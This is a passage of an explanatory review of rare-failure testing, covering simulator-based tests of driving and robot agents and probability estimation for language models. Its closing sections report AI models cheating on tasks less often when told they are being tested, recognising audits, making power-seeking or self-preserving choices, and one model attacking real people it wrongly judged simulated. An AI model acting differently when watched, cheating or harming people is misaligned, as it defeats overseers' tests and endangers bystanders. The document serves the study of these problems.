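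Constructed failures are especially likely to be false alarms. If a mistake in the simulated physics makes some crashes easy to cause, random testing will trigger them only occasionally, while a search for failures will concentrate on them. Do and colleagues warn that generators guided only by outcomes may learn to exploit such mistakes.

Sorokin and colleagues measured both kinds of error by running 592 scenarios in a simple simulator and again in a detailed one. The outcomes matched in 78.5% of scenarios for one driving system and 62.3% for the other, mostly because the car was safe in both simulators. But only 6.5% and 9.3% of the failures in the simple simulator also occurred in the detailed one, and only 11% and 25% of the failures in the detailed simulator also occurred in the simple one. These percentages are imprecise because about ten scenarios failed in both simulators.

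A tester can expose false alarms by rerunning the constructed failures in the better simulator, which is practical because there are relatively few of them. To find missed failures, the tester has to rerun scenarios that the car passed. When Sorokin and colleagues reran a sample of passes from their own searches, 20% of those from one test and 16% of those from another failed.

Some testers now replace the simulator with a *world model*, a neural network that learns how an environment responds to an agent's actions. *DreamTest* explains that such a model can generate a whole run from its starting state without using the real environment. In *WorldFailBench*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested seven world models on robots that handle objects, using 60 pairs of scenes in which a small change made the robot much less reliable. In 95.2% of comparisons, the world model understated the drop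 in reliability.

That percentage is partly a result of choosing scenes with large changes, since a model that guessed at random would usually have predicted smaller ones. The mistakes about direction are more worrying. In one case, turning a bottle by 20 degrees cut the robot's success rate from 100% to 0%. Four of the world models predicted that the robot would do better, one predicted no change, and the other two predicted a drop of only 20 percentage points. These predictions would have done little to steer a search inside any of the models toward turning the bottle.

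Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed 235 studies of the gap between simulation and reality and concluded that making a simulator more realistic doesn't by itself show that its test results match those on the road. Engineers from several companies say that how realistic a simulator must be depends on the purpose of the test (*In the Driver's Seat*, 2026). Warner and colleagues, for example, gave the truck false positions directly, so their test didn't need realistic shadows or camera images, but it did need a realistic model of the brakes and realistic sensor errors.

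## Which finds more failures when filtering and construction are compared?

Neither filtering nor construction consistently finds more failures. In the two main comparisons, a filter and a search that edits states use the same kind of failure predictor, and which one finds more depends on the task and on which failures the researchers count. The agents in both comparisons fail quite often, so the results are weak evidence about highly reliable systems.

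### Indago against the filter

In *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models*, Biagiola and Tonella compared their editing tool, Indago, with the filter that Uesato and colleagues introduced in 2018. Each method proposed 100 initial states for each of three agents: parking, humanoid and driving. It had 5 seconds to choose each state, or 30 seconds to choose each road for the driving agent. The filter scored as many random states as it could in that time and submitted the highest-scoring one.

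Over ten repetitions, with random testing and eight versions of Indago also taking part, the experiment took 210,000 runs.

| Method | Parking | Humanoid | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Replaying old failures | 31 | 1 | 13 |
| Filter | 13 | 1 | 5 |
| Best of four searches from random starts | 8 | 4 | 6 |
| Hill climber, from old failures with gradient | 13 | 3 | 11 |
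| Genetic algorithm, from old failures with gradient | 27 | 4 | 42 |

Biagiola and Tonella report that Indago found 50% more failures than the filter. That figure is for the hill climber that starts from old failures, which averaged nine failing states per 100 across the three tasks, compared with about six for the filter. The hill climber found more failures than the filter in the humanoid and driving tasks, and the two tied in parking. The genetic algorithm found nearly four times as many failures as the filter overall.

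The hill climber's failures were also more varied, by 78% when the researchers grouped them by initial state and by 74% when they grouped them by the agent's behaviour. The parking result is the most convincing because both methods found 13 failures. The hill climber's failures were spread much more evenly over the different kinds of behaviour, with an entropy of 59% compared with 23%. On the humanoid, the filter found only about one failure per 100 states, too few to show much variety. In driving, the genetic algorithm's 42 failures were less evenly spread than the filter's five.

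None of the methods seems to have found more failures by generating impossible tasks. When Biagiola and Tonella resumed training on the failing states, the agents learned to handle them.

### How much did the editing contribute?

Indago's best versions started from states in which the agent had failed during training. The filter learned from those failures through the predictor, but it could propose only new random states. Without old failures to start from, the four versions of Indago found 4 to 8 parking failures, fewer than the filter's 13. They found 2 to 6 driving failures, about the same as the filter. The humanoid was the only case in which any of them clearly beat the filter.

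Biagiola and Tonella think that whether filtering or construction finds more failures depends on the form of the initial state. A parking state consists mostly of choices from short lists, with few rules about which combinations are valid, so a program can draw a great many in 5 seconds. A humanoid state has 47 continuous numbers, and random draws are less likely to hit a dangerous combination. A road must satisfy several rules, such as not crossing itself and having at least three curves, one of them turning by at least 120 degrees. Editing a valid road should therefore be quicker than drawing a new one.

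The evidence for the last point is mixed. When the researchers dropped the rules about curves, the filter found 4 failures instead of 5, although it should have been able to draw roads faster. But those rules also keep the roads difficult, so dropping them may have made the roads easier.

The test with agents trained in easier settings removed the benefit of old failures, since replaying them found only 1 parking failure, 1 humanoid failure and 2 driving failures per 100 states. The hill climber that learned from near misses found more failures in all three tasks, which is good evidence that editing can work without useful old failures. The test doesn't show that editing beats filtering, because the researchers left out the filter, even though the near-miss predictor that guided the search could just as easily have ranked random states.

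### Predicting a failure by imagining the run

Indago's predictor learns from pairs of initial states and outcomes. A training log usually contains much more than this, including what the agent observed and did at every step. *DreamTest*, by Qinghua Xu and colleagues, uses these records to train a world model that predicts how a run will unfold. It scores an initial state as follows:

1. A neural network converts the initial state, such as a road layout, into the starting point of an imagined run.
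2. At each step, the model predicts the agent's next action and how the situation will change. It receives the road layout again every time, so a bend late in the track can still affect the imagined car when it gets there.
3. The model also estimates d, the chance that the run ends at this step, and y, the chance that the run is a failure if it does end here.
4. The model combines these estimates into a score for the run, and averages the scores of several imagined runs.

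The score of one imagined run is

sum over steps t of (1 − d₁)(1 − d₂)…(1 − dₜ₋₁) · dₜ · yₜ

Everything before yₜ is the chance that the run lasts until step t and then ends. Suppose a car has a 10% chance of ending its run at a tight bend, where the model's predicted chance of failure is 90%, and a 90% chance of reaching the end of the track, where the predicted chance is 5%. The score is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.05, or 13.5%.

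When Xu and colleagues used the highest failure estimate from any step instead of weighting the estimates in this way, average precision in parking fell from 16% to 4%.

Xu and colleagues also tested whether the imagined run was necessary by predicting failure directly from the trained model's summary of the initial state. Average precision fell from 39% to 18% in driving and from 16% to 12% in parking, but hardly changed for the humanoid. They suggest that a humanoid's starting position and speed largely determine whether it can stay upright, while a car's success depends on a longer series of decisions.

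The imagined runs aren't very accurate. An imagined car sometimes keeps driving past the point where the real one crashed. This lowers the scores, but it does little harm if dangerous roads still score higher than safe ones.

### One predictor with three searches

Xu and colleagues then gave each method 50 runs to find failures and repeated the test ten times. Their version of the filter, which they call ranking, scored 3,000 random states and ran the top 50. The genetic algorithm and the hill climber came from Indago and started from old failures. All three methods used the average score of ten *DreamTest* models.

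| Task | Ranking | Genetic algorithm | Hill climber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | 6.6 | 10.1 | 14.5 |
| Humanoid | 21.5 | 21.4 | 19.9 |
| Driving | 12.2 | 3.8 | 4.7 |

The figures are average counts of new failures, excluding any already in the training log. In parking, the hill climber found more than twice as many as ranking, but in driving, ranking found about three times as many as either search. Both differences were statistically significant. On the humanoid, the methods were practically equal.

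Ranking scored only 3,000 states in total, while each search could score up to 5,000 for each of the 50 states it proposed, or 250,000 in all. Ranking still did better in driving, and a larger pool might have narrowed the gap in parking by making the filter more selective, as larger batches did in 2018. Scoring 250,000 states at 10 milliseconds each would take about 42 minutes.

Filtering by ranking also benefited more from a better predictor than the genetic algorithm did. With ten simple networks of the kind Indago uses, ranking found 2.7 new parking failures and the genetic algorithm found 11.2. Switching to *DreamTest* models more than doubled ranking's parking total but didn't improve the genetic algorithm's. In driving, the switch raised ranking's total from 6.4 to 12.2, while the genetic algorithm's fell from 5.5 to 3.8.

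Averaging ten models instead of using one raised ranking's totals by 43% to 69%. On the humanoid, it more than doubled the genetic algorithm's total, from 8.9 to 21.4. This makes sense because a state that exploits one model's mistake is less likely to exploit mistakes in the other nine.

The driving test also suggests that editing may not be the quicker way to produce valid roads. The hill climber took 30 to 40 hours to propose and test 50 roads, while ranking took about half an hour. The hill climber was slow mostly because its edits kept producing invalid roads. Many of the old failures were already close to the limit of what the rules allow.

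INDAGO-Nexus, the later tool that searches for varied failures, was run only in the parking test. Bartlett and colleagues had compared it with Indago's genetic algorithm but not with a filter. In the parking test, it found 5.7 new failures. With a single simple network of the same kind, the genetic algorithm found 5.4 and the ranking filter found 2.0, so both searches beat the filter.

### Stale labels and replayed failures

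Xu and colleagues made two corrections that earlier comparisons lacked. One was for outdated labels in the training log. When they reran the logged states with the finished agents, the outcome changed for 2% of parking states, 8% of humanoid states and 10% of roads.

These percentages seem small only because most of the logged runs were successes. About 60% of the logged failures in parking and on the humanoid became successes, as did 38% of those in driving. Some of this is probably chance rather than improvement. On the humanoid, 439 failures became successes and 406 successes became failures. These counts are nearly equal, as one would expect if the same pose sometimes leads to a fall and sometimes doesn't.

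The other correction is for searches that start from old failures and are credited with finding them again. Xu and colleagues left out any failing state that matched a logged failure to four decimal places.

In driving, this reversed the result. The genetic algorithm produced 36.8 failures in 50 runs, three times as many as ranking's 12.2 new ones, but 33.0 of them were exact replays. The remaining 3.8 covered only about one kind of behaviour, compared with nearly five for ranking. Xu and colleagues suspect that the accurate predictor kept the search close to a known bad road, where small changes reproduced the same crash. A less accurate predictor might have let the search move further away and find other failures.

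### Does Indago's advantage survive the corrections?

Biagiola and Tonella counted every failing state, including any that Indago returned unchanged. Indago could easily have returned some unchanged, because the hill climber keeps its starting state if no edit scores higher, and the genetic algorithm repeatedly adds old failures to its population.

Indago's driving result is the most doubtful. If nine-tenths of the genetic algorithm's 42 failures were replays, as in *DreamTest*, only about four would be new, compared with the filter's five. The true share could be quite different, because the two papers used different predictors and training records. But the versions of Indago that started from random roads had no old failures to return, and found only 2 to 6 failures.

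Old failures seem more useful in parking than on the humanoid. Both searches beat ranking in the *DreamTest* parking test even though replays didn't count, so they must have turned some old failures into new ones. This makes it more likely that at least some of the 27 parking failures in the 2023 test were also new. On the humanoid, replays can't explain Indago's advantage, but that advantage was only two or three extra failures per 100 states, and the later test found no real difference between filtering and editing.

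Stale labels are less of a problem for the 2023 comparison. Biagiola and Tonella ran the finished agent from every proposed state, so outdated labels couldn't create false failures. The labels could still have misled the predictor, but the filter and the search both relied on it. The search was probably affected more, because it keeps moving towards high scores and may also start from a state that the agent has learned to handle. Correcting the labels might have helped Indago.

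### Why did random driving tests find so few failures?

*DreamTest* reports far fewer failures from random testing than its other results would suggest. The finished driving agent failed on 12.8% of the logged roads. At that rate, ten repetitions of 50 random roads would produce about 64 failures, but random testing found at most seven, an average of 0.7 per repetition.

Chance can't explain such a large gap. The rule against replays can't explain it either, because a random road will almost never match a logged one to four decimal places. When Xu and colleagues reran the logged roads on which the agent had once succeeded, it still failed about 6% of the time, at least four times the random rate.

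The logged roads may have been harder than the ones the program drew for the random test, or the reruns may have used different simulator settings. Xu and colleagues don't discuss the discrepancy. The random result does agree with the 2023 experiment, in which about one random road in 100 led to failure.

If the random figure is right, ranking did much better than the comparison with logged roads suggests. About 24% of the roads chosen by ranking led to failure, which is less than twice the rate among logged roads but at least 17 times the rate among random roads.

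### None of these agents was highly reliable

On the relabelled states, the *DreamTest* agents failed between 1.4% and 12.8% of the time. Even if the driving agent's true rate is nearer 1%, a tester could expect to find a failure in any of these systems with about 100 random runs. The 2023 agents failed at similar rates.

At these rates, a pool of 3,000 random parking states contains about 42 that lead to failure, so the test mainly measures how well the predictor can pick them out. If one state in a million led to failure, only about one pool in 330 would contain any, and even a perfect predictor would nearly always find none.

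An editing search could still build a failing state in that situation, but it would have fewer old failures to start from, and its predictor would have learned from fewer examples. Indago's test with easier training settings is the closest to this case because the parking and driving logs contained very few usable failures. But the parking agent still failed on about one random state in 100, and the test didn't include a filter for comparison. We therefore can't tell from these experiments whether construction starts to find more failures than filtering as failures become very rare.

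### Fuzzers against random testing

A third comparison, *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Kang, You and colleagues, 2026), includes a trained generator but no predictor-based filters. Five testing tools and plain random testing each ran five times, for 12 hours at a time, on the same hardware. The agents drove a weak car out of a valley, walked on two legs over rough ground, and drove through simulated city traffic. They failed in 1.1%, 1.6% and 7.2% of random runs, respectively.

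A failure counted only if another trained agent could succeed from the same initial state. This excluded impossible tasks, but it may also have excluded hard but solvable ones that both agents failed.

| Method | Mountain Car | Two-legged walker | City driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 5,731 (0.9%) | 8,026 (1.8%) | 157 (6.6%) |
| MDPFuzz | 5,861 (1.3%) | 11,945 (3.3%) | 291 (15.2%) |
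| QD | 5,455 (1.2%) | 7,330 (5.6%) | 195 (9.0%) |
| Diffusion generator | 1,210 (0.5%) | 1,050 (1.0%) | 188 (7.9%) |
| CureFuzz | 1,045 (1.2%) | 1,000 (1.1%) | 140 (6.3%) |
| SeqDivFuzz | 1,048 (1.2%) | 97 (1.3%) | 77 (3.8%) |

Each cell gives the number of distinct failures, followed by the share of runs that produced one. MDPFuzz, which edits states and runs the agent from each, found the most failures in all three tasks. Random testing came second in two of them, ahead of the diffusion generator and SeqDivFuzz, which stops a run early if it resembles earlier ones.

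The time limit favours fast methods. On the walker, random testing completed about 445,000 runs in 12 hours, while the diffusion generator completed about 101,000. QD found fewer walker failures in total than random testing, but three times as many per run. A tester with a physical robot would care more about failures per run, so they would probably prefer QD.

The generator did relatively better in city driving, the most complicated task. Its failures there covered 10.4 kinds of behaviour on average, compared with 6.2 for random testing and 2 for MDPFuzz. On the walker, however, the generator covered 2 kinds and random testing covered almost 16. The city driving results are quite uncertain, since the standard deviation of MDPFuzz's total was 55% of its average across the five repetitions.

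Kang and colleagues also retrained the walker on the failures from each method, then tested the retrained agents with all six methods. SeqDivFuzz had found the fewest failures, but retraining on them left fewer for every method to find. Retraining on CureFuzz's failures increased the number that random testing found by 48%. A developer who wants to repair an agent therefore can't choose a testing method by its failure count alone.

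### An earlier comparison with rarer failures

Vardhan and Sztipanovits tested a generator on much rarer failures, using the simulated car that brakes for an obstacle. Their generator was a *Gaussian mixture*, a combination of several bell curves. They fitted it to the initial states from which the car had failed late in training, then drew new states from it. They compared it with the 2018 filter and also tried alternating between the two, refitting the generator whenever the filter found a failure.

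| Method | Only starting speed varies | Speed and road surface vary |
|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 10,738 | 22,252 |
| Filter | 6 | 36 |
| Generator | 3,991 | 4 |
| Filter and generator in turn | 3 | 5 |

The figures are the average number of runs per failure, over 100 failures. In the simpler version, the generator needed a little over a third as many runs as random testing, but hundreds of times as many as the filter. Vardhan and Sztipanovits explain that a generator does badly when the failures in the training record are far from those of the finished controller. They also fitted the generator to only the last 300 training runs in the simpler version, compared with the last 5,000 in the harder one. In the harder version, the generator needed only a ninth as many runs as the filter.

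The combination did well in both versions. In the simpler one, taking turns without refitting the generator would have needed about 12 runs per failure, since every other run would have been almost wasted. The combination needed three, so most of the improvement probably came from refitting the generator to new failures. But a generator just refitted to a crash at one speed can find the next crash by trying almost the same speed. Vardhan and Sztipanovits didn't measure how different the 100 failures were, so some of the advantage may come from finding the same failure repeatedly.

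## How are rare failures found in language models?

In a language model, the initial state x is the prompt. For an agent, it is the whole task scenario, including the instructions, files and tools. The randomness Z comes from how the model writes its answer, one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities.

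Testers can therefore calculate how likely a particular answer is without waiting for it to appear, which is impossible with a humanoid. They do this by multiplying the probabilities of the answer's tokens. If an answer has ten tokens, each with a probability of 10%, the model will produce it on average once in 10 billion tries. Testers also control the random draws, so they can make rare answers, as well as rare prompts, more common.

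### Rare prompts and rare outputs

A language model's failures, like the humanoid's, can be concentrated or diffuse. Suppose two models each give dangerous instructions in one conversation in a million. The concentrated model gives them every time it receives one of a few strange prompts, and the diffuse model is equally likely to give them whatever the prompt.

To make the concentrated model fail, a tester has to find the strange prompts. The tester can use any prompt with the diffuse model but has to find the rare outputs that are failures. If the software were set to pick the most likely token at every step instead of drawing at random, the diffuse model would almost certainly refuse every time, while the concentrated model could fail as often as before.

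### Estimating the chance of a rare prompt

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied how often a random prompt would make a model's next token one particular harmless token, such as an unusual word. They always took the model's most likely token, so only the prompt determined whether the target appeared.

"Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models" tested estimation methods on three small models, with one, two and four layers, and eight kinds of random prompt, including strings of hexadecimal digits and jumbles of English words. For each model and kind of prompt, it used 256 target tokens with probabilities between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000, as measured on 4.3 billion random prompts. Each method could run the model only 65,536 times, so random testing would produce even the most common targets less than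 once on average.

Two of their four methods apply importance sampling to the prompts.

- *Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling* looks at each position in the prompt separately. It uses gradients to estimate how much each possible token there would raise the target's score, s, and draws a token with probability proportional to P(token) · e^(s/T). A smaller T means a stronger push towards the target.
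- *Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling* scores the whole prompt. It takes a random walk through possible prompts, replacing one token at a time, and accepts or rejects each change by a rule that makes it visit prompts in proportion to P(prompt) · e^(score/T).

The random walk can find combinations of tokens that the simpler method misses. For example, if the target's score is high only when the last two tokens of the prompt match, no single token helps on its own.

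The other two methods run the model only on ordinary random prompts and extrapolate from its *activations*, the internal numbers it uses to calculate its output. They don't need to find a prompt that produces the target.

*Gaussian Logit Difference* is the simpler method. It records how far the target token's score falls below the highest score, roughly fits a bell curve to these gaps, and uses the curve to estimate the probability that the target scores highest. If the average gap is six standard deviations, the estimate is about 1 in a billion. But the actual gaps may not follow a bell curve that far from the average, and a slight difference in shape can change such a small probability by a large factor.

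*Quadratic Logit Decomposition* splits each set of activations into two parts that are uncorrelated across the sample. It then treats the parts as independent and combines every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 real samples into 4.3 billion artificial ones. Suppose the target appears only when both parts are extreme, and each part is extreme for one prompt in 10,000. The real sample will contain six or seven prompts where the first part is extreme, six or seven where the second is, and almost certainly none where both are. Both parts will be extreme in about 43 of the artificial samples, which gives the correct estimate of 1 in 100 million. The estimate will be wrong if the two parts, though uncorrelated, depend on each other in the extremes.

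### Why searching beat extrapolating

Wu and Hilton scored an estimate q of a true probability p by

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

A perfect estimate scores zero. An estimate ten times too high scores 1.4, and one ten times too low scores 6.7, so the formula penalizes underestimates, which give false reassurance, more heavily than overestimates.

Both importance-sampling methods did better than Quadratic Logit Decomposition, which did better than Gaussian Logit Difference. Gaussian Logit Difference was barely better than giving the same estimate for every token. The token-by-token method was best on the smaller models and the random walk was best on the larger ones, probably because larger models respond more to combinations of tokens. Which of these two did better also depended on the kind of prompt.

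These results slightly overstate the accuracy of all four methods. Many of the raw estimates were zero, so Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities of other tokens. Someone testing for an unknown failure would not have those probabilities. The true probabilities are also imprecise for the rarest outputs, because an output with a probability of 1 in a billion appears only about four times in 4.3 billion prompts.

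The setting is also very different from that of real failures. The prompts are mostly nonsense, and a developer who feared one particular token could block it. Wu and Hilton acknowledge that the failures people worry about usually involve long answers or actions in the outside world.

"Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models" argues that extrapolation may still prove useful, because importance sampling can work only if it finds a failing prompt. The paper's example is a model that calculates a cryptographic hash of its input, a scrambled code that nobody can feasibly reverse. No search will find an input that produces a chosen 256-bit code, but treating the output as random gives an estimated chance of 1 in 2^256. A language model that misbehaves only after a secret password could defeat a search in the same way.

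### Forecasting the riskiest query

Jones and colleagues extrapolate from the riskiest queries in a small sample to a much larger deployment, also without searching for failing prompts. They use *extreme value theory*, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample.

They convert each query's failure probability f*(x) into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln f*(x))

For a wide range of distributions, the highest scores follow a simple pattern, called a Gumbel tail:

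ln(share of queries that score above ψ) = aψ + b

Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores in the sample. In a deployment of n queries, the riskiest query should have roughly the score that only a fraction 1/n of queries exceed, so its forecast score is (−ln n − b)/a. The slope a is negative, so the forecast score rises with n.

Suppose the riskiest of 1,000 test queries has a failure probability of 1 in a million, and the tenth riskiest has one of 1 in 100 million. Those two queries stand for the top 0.1% and the top 1%. Their scores are −2.63 and −2.91, so each tenfold increase in the number of queries adds about 0.29 to the score. (A real forecast would use all ten queries.)

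| Number of queries | Score of the riskiest | Its failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.91 | 1 in 100 million |
| 1,000 | −2.63 | 1 in a million |
| 10,000 | −2.34 | 1 in 32,000 |
| 100,000 | −2.05 | 1 in 2,400 |
| 1 million | −1.76 | 1 in 340 |

A tester who ran each of the 1,000 queries once would almost certainly see no failures. But a deployment of a million queries is forecast to include one that fails about 0.3% of the time.

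The forecast is very sensitive to small changes in the sample. If the riskiest test query had a failure probability of 1 in 10 million instead of 1 in a million, the forecast for 100,000 queries would be 1 in 230,000, almost a hundred times lower. Fitting ten points reduces this sensitivity but doesn't remove it.

### How accurate were the forecasts?

For the main test, a language model wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, trying to get instructions for making the substance. Jones and colleagues calculated the chance that each of four Claude models would respond to a query with one particular harmful text. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest chance among 10,000 to 90,000 queries.

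The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, but their average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, those that missed by more than a factor of ten were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, so a single forecast warrants caution. The method usually erred on the safe side, underestimating the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

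A model can give the same harmful instructions in different words, so a single text doesn't represent every harmful answer. Jones and colleagues therefore ran a smaller test in which they sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries and checked them for a keyword that suggested harmful content. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the riskiest query would produce the keyword more than half the time. Sampling this many answers takes far more computing, but testers can reduce it by stopping early on queries that clearly won't be among the ten riskiest.

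They also tested whether a developer's instructions, such as a request to act as a health assistant, would make Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose power-seeking or self-preserving actions in multiple-choice questions. The forecasts of the highest probability of such a choice were off by an average of 5 percentage points. When no instructions in the sample had pushed that probability above 50%, which is when a developer most needs a forecast, the average error was 14 points.

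A forecast can also help a tester with a fixed budget choose between drawing many queries from a cheap model and drawing fewer from a better, more expensive one. Choosing by forecast gave the right model 63% of the time, not much better than the 54% from always choosing the model that was more often right. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

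### Forecasting or searching?

Jones and colleagues considered searching directly for failing prompts. They warn that a search can find cases too rare to matter, and that it can also miss failures that do occur if it edits the wrong part of the input or stops at a local optimum. For example, a search that changes only the user's message won't find a failure that depends on the developer's instructions.

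But a forecast can also miss failures, because it assumes that the riskiest queries in deployment continue a pattern already visible in the sample. That assumption does not hold for the concentrated model from the start of this section, which fails every time on one prompt in a million and never on the others. All 1,000 test queries would almost certainly have a failure probability of zero, leaving no trend to extend. The method works best when the probability of failure varies gradually across queries.

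Each forecast in these experiments covered at most about a thousand times as many queries as its sample. Jones and colleagues expect the trend to continue to billions of queries, but checking that would require a test set that large.

### Sampling from an altered model

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, deal with the diffuse case. They keep the prompt fixed and estimate how often the model will produce a rare output. To do this, they sample from a copy of the model altered to produce the rare output much more often. They give each failing output y an importance weight of p(y)/q(y), its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered copy.

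Uesato and colleagues used much the same idea when they learned from weaker agents in the humanoid task. But they could use the early controllers only to choose which poses to try, because nobody could calculate how much likelier a fall was for those controllers than for the finished one. With language models, the tester can calculate p(y)/q(y) exactly. Weighting by this ratio corrects for differences between the two models, as long as the copy can produce every failure the original can.

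A drawback of using the altered copy is that it really produces the failures. If the failure is an agent deleting a database, the tester has to run the copy with a database that nobody needs.

### What the weights do to the error

An output's weight is the product of one ratio per token. If each ratio in a 50-token answer is 10% too high, the weight is about 117 times its correct value. An altered model therefore has to stay close to the original at every token while still failing much more often.

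Yang and colleagues split the squared relative error of the estimate into two parts:

(1/N) × [(1 − r)/r + D/r]

Here N is the number of outputs drawn from the altered model, r is the share of its outputs that fail, and D measures how unevenly the weights are spread among those failures. If the alteration multiplied the probability of every failing output by the same factor, D would be zero, and the relative error with 128 outputs and r = 10% would be about 27%.

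In practice, the error was much larger. The test used GPT-2 Small, a model with about 120 million parameters, and outputs with probabilities between 1 in a billion and 1 in 10 million. With 128 outputs per estimate, 95% of estimates were within an average of 1.17 orders of magnitude of the truth, a factor of about 15. Most of this error probably comes from uneven weights, since with equal weights even a modest share of failures would give much better precision.

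A factor of 15 is still useful at these probabilities, because 128 ordinary outputs would almost certainly contain no failures. The table below shows how many outputs from GPT-2 Small it took for 95% of estimates to be within a factor of ten of the true value.

| Rare output | Probability | Random outputs needed | Altered outputs needed | Computing saved, including training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
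| One chosen token somewhere in 50 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 92 million | 1,103 | 949-fold |
| Three chosen tokens in order | 1.3 in a million | 2.4 million | 1,152 | 35-fold |
| Three chosen tokens in any order | 3.7 in a million | 805,000 | 4,096 | 11-fold |
| Three common tokens in order | 2.6 in 1,000 | 1,156 | 96 | none (59 times more) |

The figures in the top row are averages over ten tokens. The random-testing figures follow the rule of three, since a single failure in 3/p outputs gives an estimate of p/3, which is well within a factor of ten of p.

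The altered copy must be trained before it can produce an estimate, and this training took 38,400 outputs for each single-token case. That is wasteful if the failure would have turned up in a thousand random tries. For the three ordered tokens, the method used less computing than random sampling once the probability of failure fell to roughly 1 in 30,000.

Failures were harder to find when they could happen in more ways. For example, a failure of three tokens in any order can happen in six ways, and the altered model has to cover all of them. Failures were also harder to find in Gemma-2, the larger of the two models tested, with about 2.6 billion parameters. With ten-token answers, Gemma-2 needed about 1,445 outputs, compared with 349 for GPT-2 Small.

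Yang and colleagues could check the true probability of each of the 319 rare outputs. For a single token, they could do this without the altered model. At every step of an ordinary answer, the original model already computes that token's probability, and adding up these probabilities until the token appears gives an accurate estimate, even if it never appears. The experiments show that the estimator works for these outputs, but testers need it more for real failures, most of which have no such shortcut.

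Some evidence comes from more realistic failures. Yang and colleagues cite a 2026 method by Angell and colleagues that reduced the number of samples 10- to 20-fold for harmful outputs with probabilities around 1 in 10,000, but the method requires existing examples of the harmful behaviour.

### Failures that the altered model leaves out

Training an altered model to fail more often can make it fail in fewer ways. Once it has found one way to produce the rare output, further training may reinforce that way and make the others less likely. Yang and colleagues add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, and adjust the penalty's strength according to how uneven the weights are. They acknowledge that this measure can't reveal a way of failing that the altered model never produces.

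If the altered model takes an important route only very rarely, most estimates are too low and a few are far too high, as happened with the rarely sampled humanoid poses.

The experiments' accuracy measure hides part of this problem. Yang and colleagues report the error within which 95% of estimates fall, because an average would depend on a few huge overestimates that may not turn up in any feasible number of repetitions. That is a good reason, but an estimator that always misses 80% of the failure probability is still within a factor of ten. An estimator can therefore pass this test while missing most of the ways a model fails.

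### Training a model to write the prompts

Testers who want examples of failures, rather than an estimate, can train another model to write prompts that cause them. *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (2025) describes an *investigator*, a language model trained by reinforcement learning to make a target model behave in a chosen way. The behaviour can be an exact piece of text or anything a written description can define. The investigator succeeded more than 80% of the time with both kinds of behaviour and did better than the methods it was compared with.

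An 80% success rate means the target model can usually be made to misbehave. It doesn't measure how often ordinary users would make it misbehave, just as the 94.6% collision rate in the truck test didn't measure the truck's safety.

In principle, a tester could use weights to estimate how often failures would occur in real use. Wu and Hilton point out that any method of finding failing prompts can become an importance-sampling method if the tester can calculate the weights. Because the investigator is itself a language model, the tester can calculate how likely it was to write a given prompt. The tester also needs the probability that a user would write that prompt, and could estimate this with a second language model that imitates real prompts.

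The difficulty is again that the ratios multiply. If the investigator makes each token of a 100-token prompt twice as likely as a real user would, the weight is 1/2^100, or less than one in a million trillion trillion. Such a prompt will never occur by chance. The failure can still do harm, because thousands of other wordings may have the same effect, and an attacker can copy a prompt that no one would write by accident. But because the weights are so small, a large collection of successful prompts can contain almost no information about p.

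### When the model recognises a test

All of these methods rely on the model behaving in a test as it would in real use. Recent models often detect that they are being tested, and some then behave differently.

cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses the safety report for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. Investigators used tools that read the model's internal activations, and judged that in 43% of the audit transcripts, treating the situation as a test had shaped a substantive choice. The figure for three earlier models was between 32% and 36%. As cheema points out, the report gives little indication of whether this made the model's behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

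Telling a model that it is being tested can make its behaviour look better. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small, tentative experiment that gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a deliberate opportunity to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made hardly any difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it.

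Suppose a rare failure fell by the same factor of about five, from 1 in 10,000 in real use to 1 in 50,000 in tests the model recognised, and that the model recognised 90% of tests. The measured failure rate would be about 1 in 36,000, less than a third of the true rate. Running more tests would reduce the random error in this estimate but not the bias. Importance weights wouldn't remove the bias either, because they correct for how often a prompt appears, not for a change in how the model responds to it.

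Recognising a test can also make a model's behaviour look worse. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations from real use. In the tests, an agent came across a warning, a restriction or an obstacle during a long task. All six models did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's correct purpose raised its success rate substantially, and telling it a wrong purpose lowered it. The gap between tests and real use was largest for the models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly.

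A model may also behave recklessly because it mistakes real people for simulated ones, and this mistake is itself a dangerous kind of failure. During a cybersecurity test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the situation in simulation and found that the model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

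### What recognition does to constructed and sampled cases

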